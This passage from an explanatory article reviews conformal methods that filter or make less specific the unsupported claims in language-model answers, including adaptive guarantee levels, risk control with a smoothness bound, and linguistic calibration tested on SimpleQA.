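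The other remedy is to vary the level of the guarantee from prompt to prompt. The operator sets a goal of keeping at least 70% of the claims, and a model trained on separate data predicts how strict the guarantee can be for each prompt while meeting that goal. When a user asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted almost the whole answer at a 90% target but kept nearly all of it at 63%.

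Across the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. They were accurate on average, so about 70% to 80% of the answers promised at that level contained no unsupported claims. But at 63%, more than one answer in three may contain an unsupported claim. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the claims, mostly against reference answers written by other language models, so the 63% describes agreement with those references.

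Varying the level therefore trades the strength of the guarantee against usefulness separately for each prompt. This can still help a reader who sees the level and checks the doubtful answers. If the interface hides the level, the reader gets more text with no warning that the guarantee is weaker.

Prinster and colleagues later used the same medical data to limit the average share of remaining claims that are false, which plain conformal risk control can't bound. Their version starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it until the adjusted average first exceeds α. The expected share of false claims is then at most

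α + Kε,

where K limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold and ε measures how far the threshold moves when one calibration example changes. The method kept the false share within its target and retained at least as many true claims as two older methods, often many more. Strictly speaking, a hard filter doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition, because the share of false claims jumps each time the filter deletes a claim. The test results are therefore better support for the method here than the formula. The gain comes from wasting less on the safety margin, so the filter can operate closer to the limit.

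### Making a claim less specific

In Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, the model's own uncertainty determines how vague a doubtful claim should become:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question from Llama 3 8B and group those with the same meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add similar ones, which gives a series of growing sets.
3. Have GPT-4o write a claim for each set that covers the answers inside it and excludes the others.
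4. Use Learn then Test to decide what share of the sampled answers a claim must cover to be true often enough.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4o answers correctly only 38.2% of the time, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. Accuracy stayed just above the guaranteed minimum, so the method didn't make claims much vaguer than the guarantee required. Asking the model directly to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with words like "someone" whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

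The loss counts only false claims, so it doesn't penalise lost detail. The researchers also trained a smaller model to rewrite claims at different confidence levels. At a moderate level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994", which a reader could still use. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate, which sounds odd and tells the reader little more than deleting the claim would.

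Like C-SafeGen's resampling, this method changes what the user gets when the filter acts. If the alternative is deletion, a correct birth year is clearly more useful, so the trade-off improves. But Jiang and colleagues report accuracy without measuring how much useful detail remains, so the size of the gain is unknown. They also count vague answers as correct when an ordinary accuracy test would reject them, which makes their method's lead over GPT-4o on SimpleQA hard to interpret. A fairer test would compare how well separate groups of people complete a task using the rewritten answers, the filtered answers or the originals.
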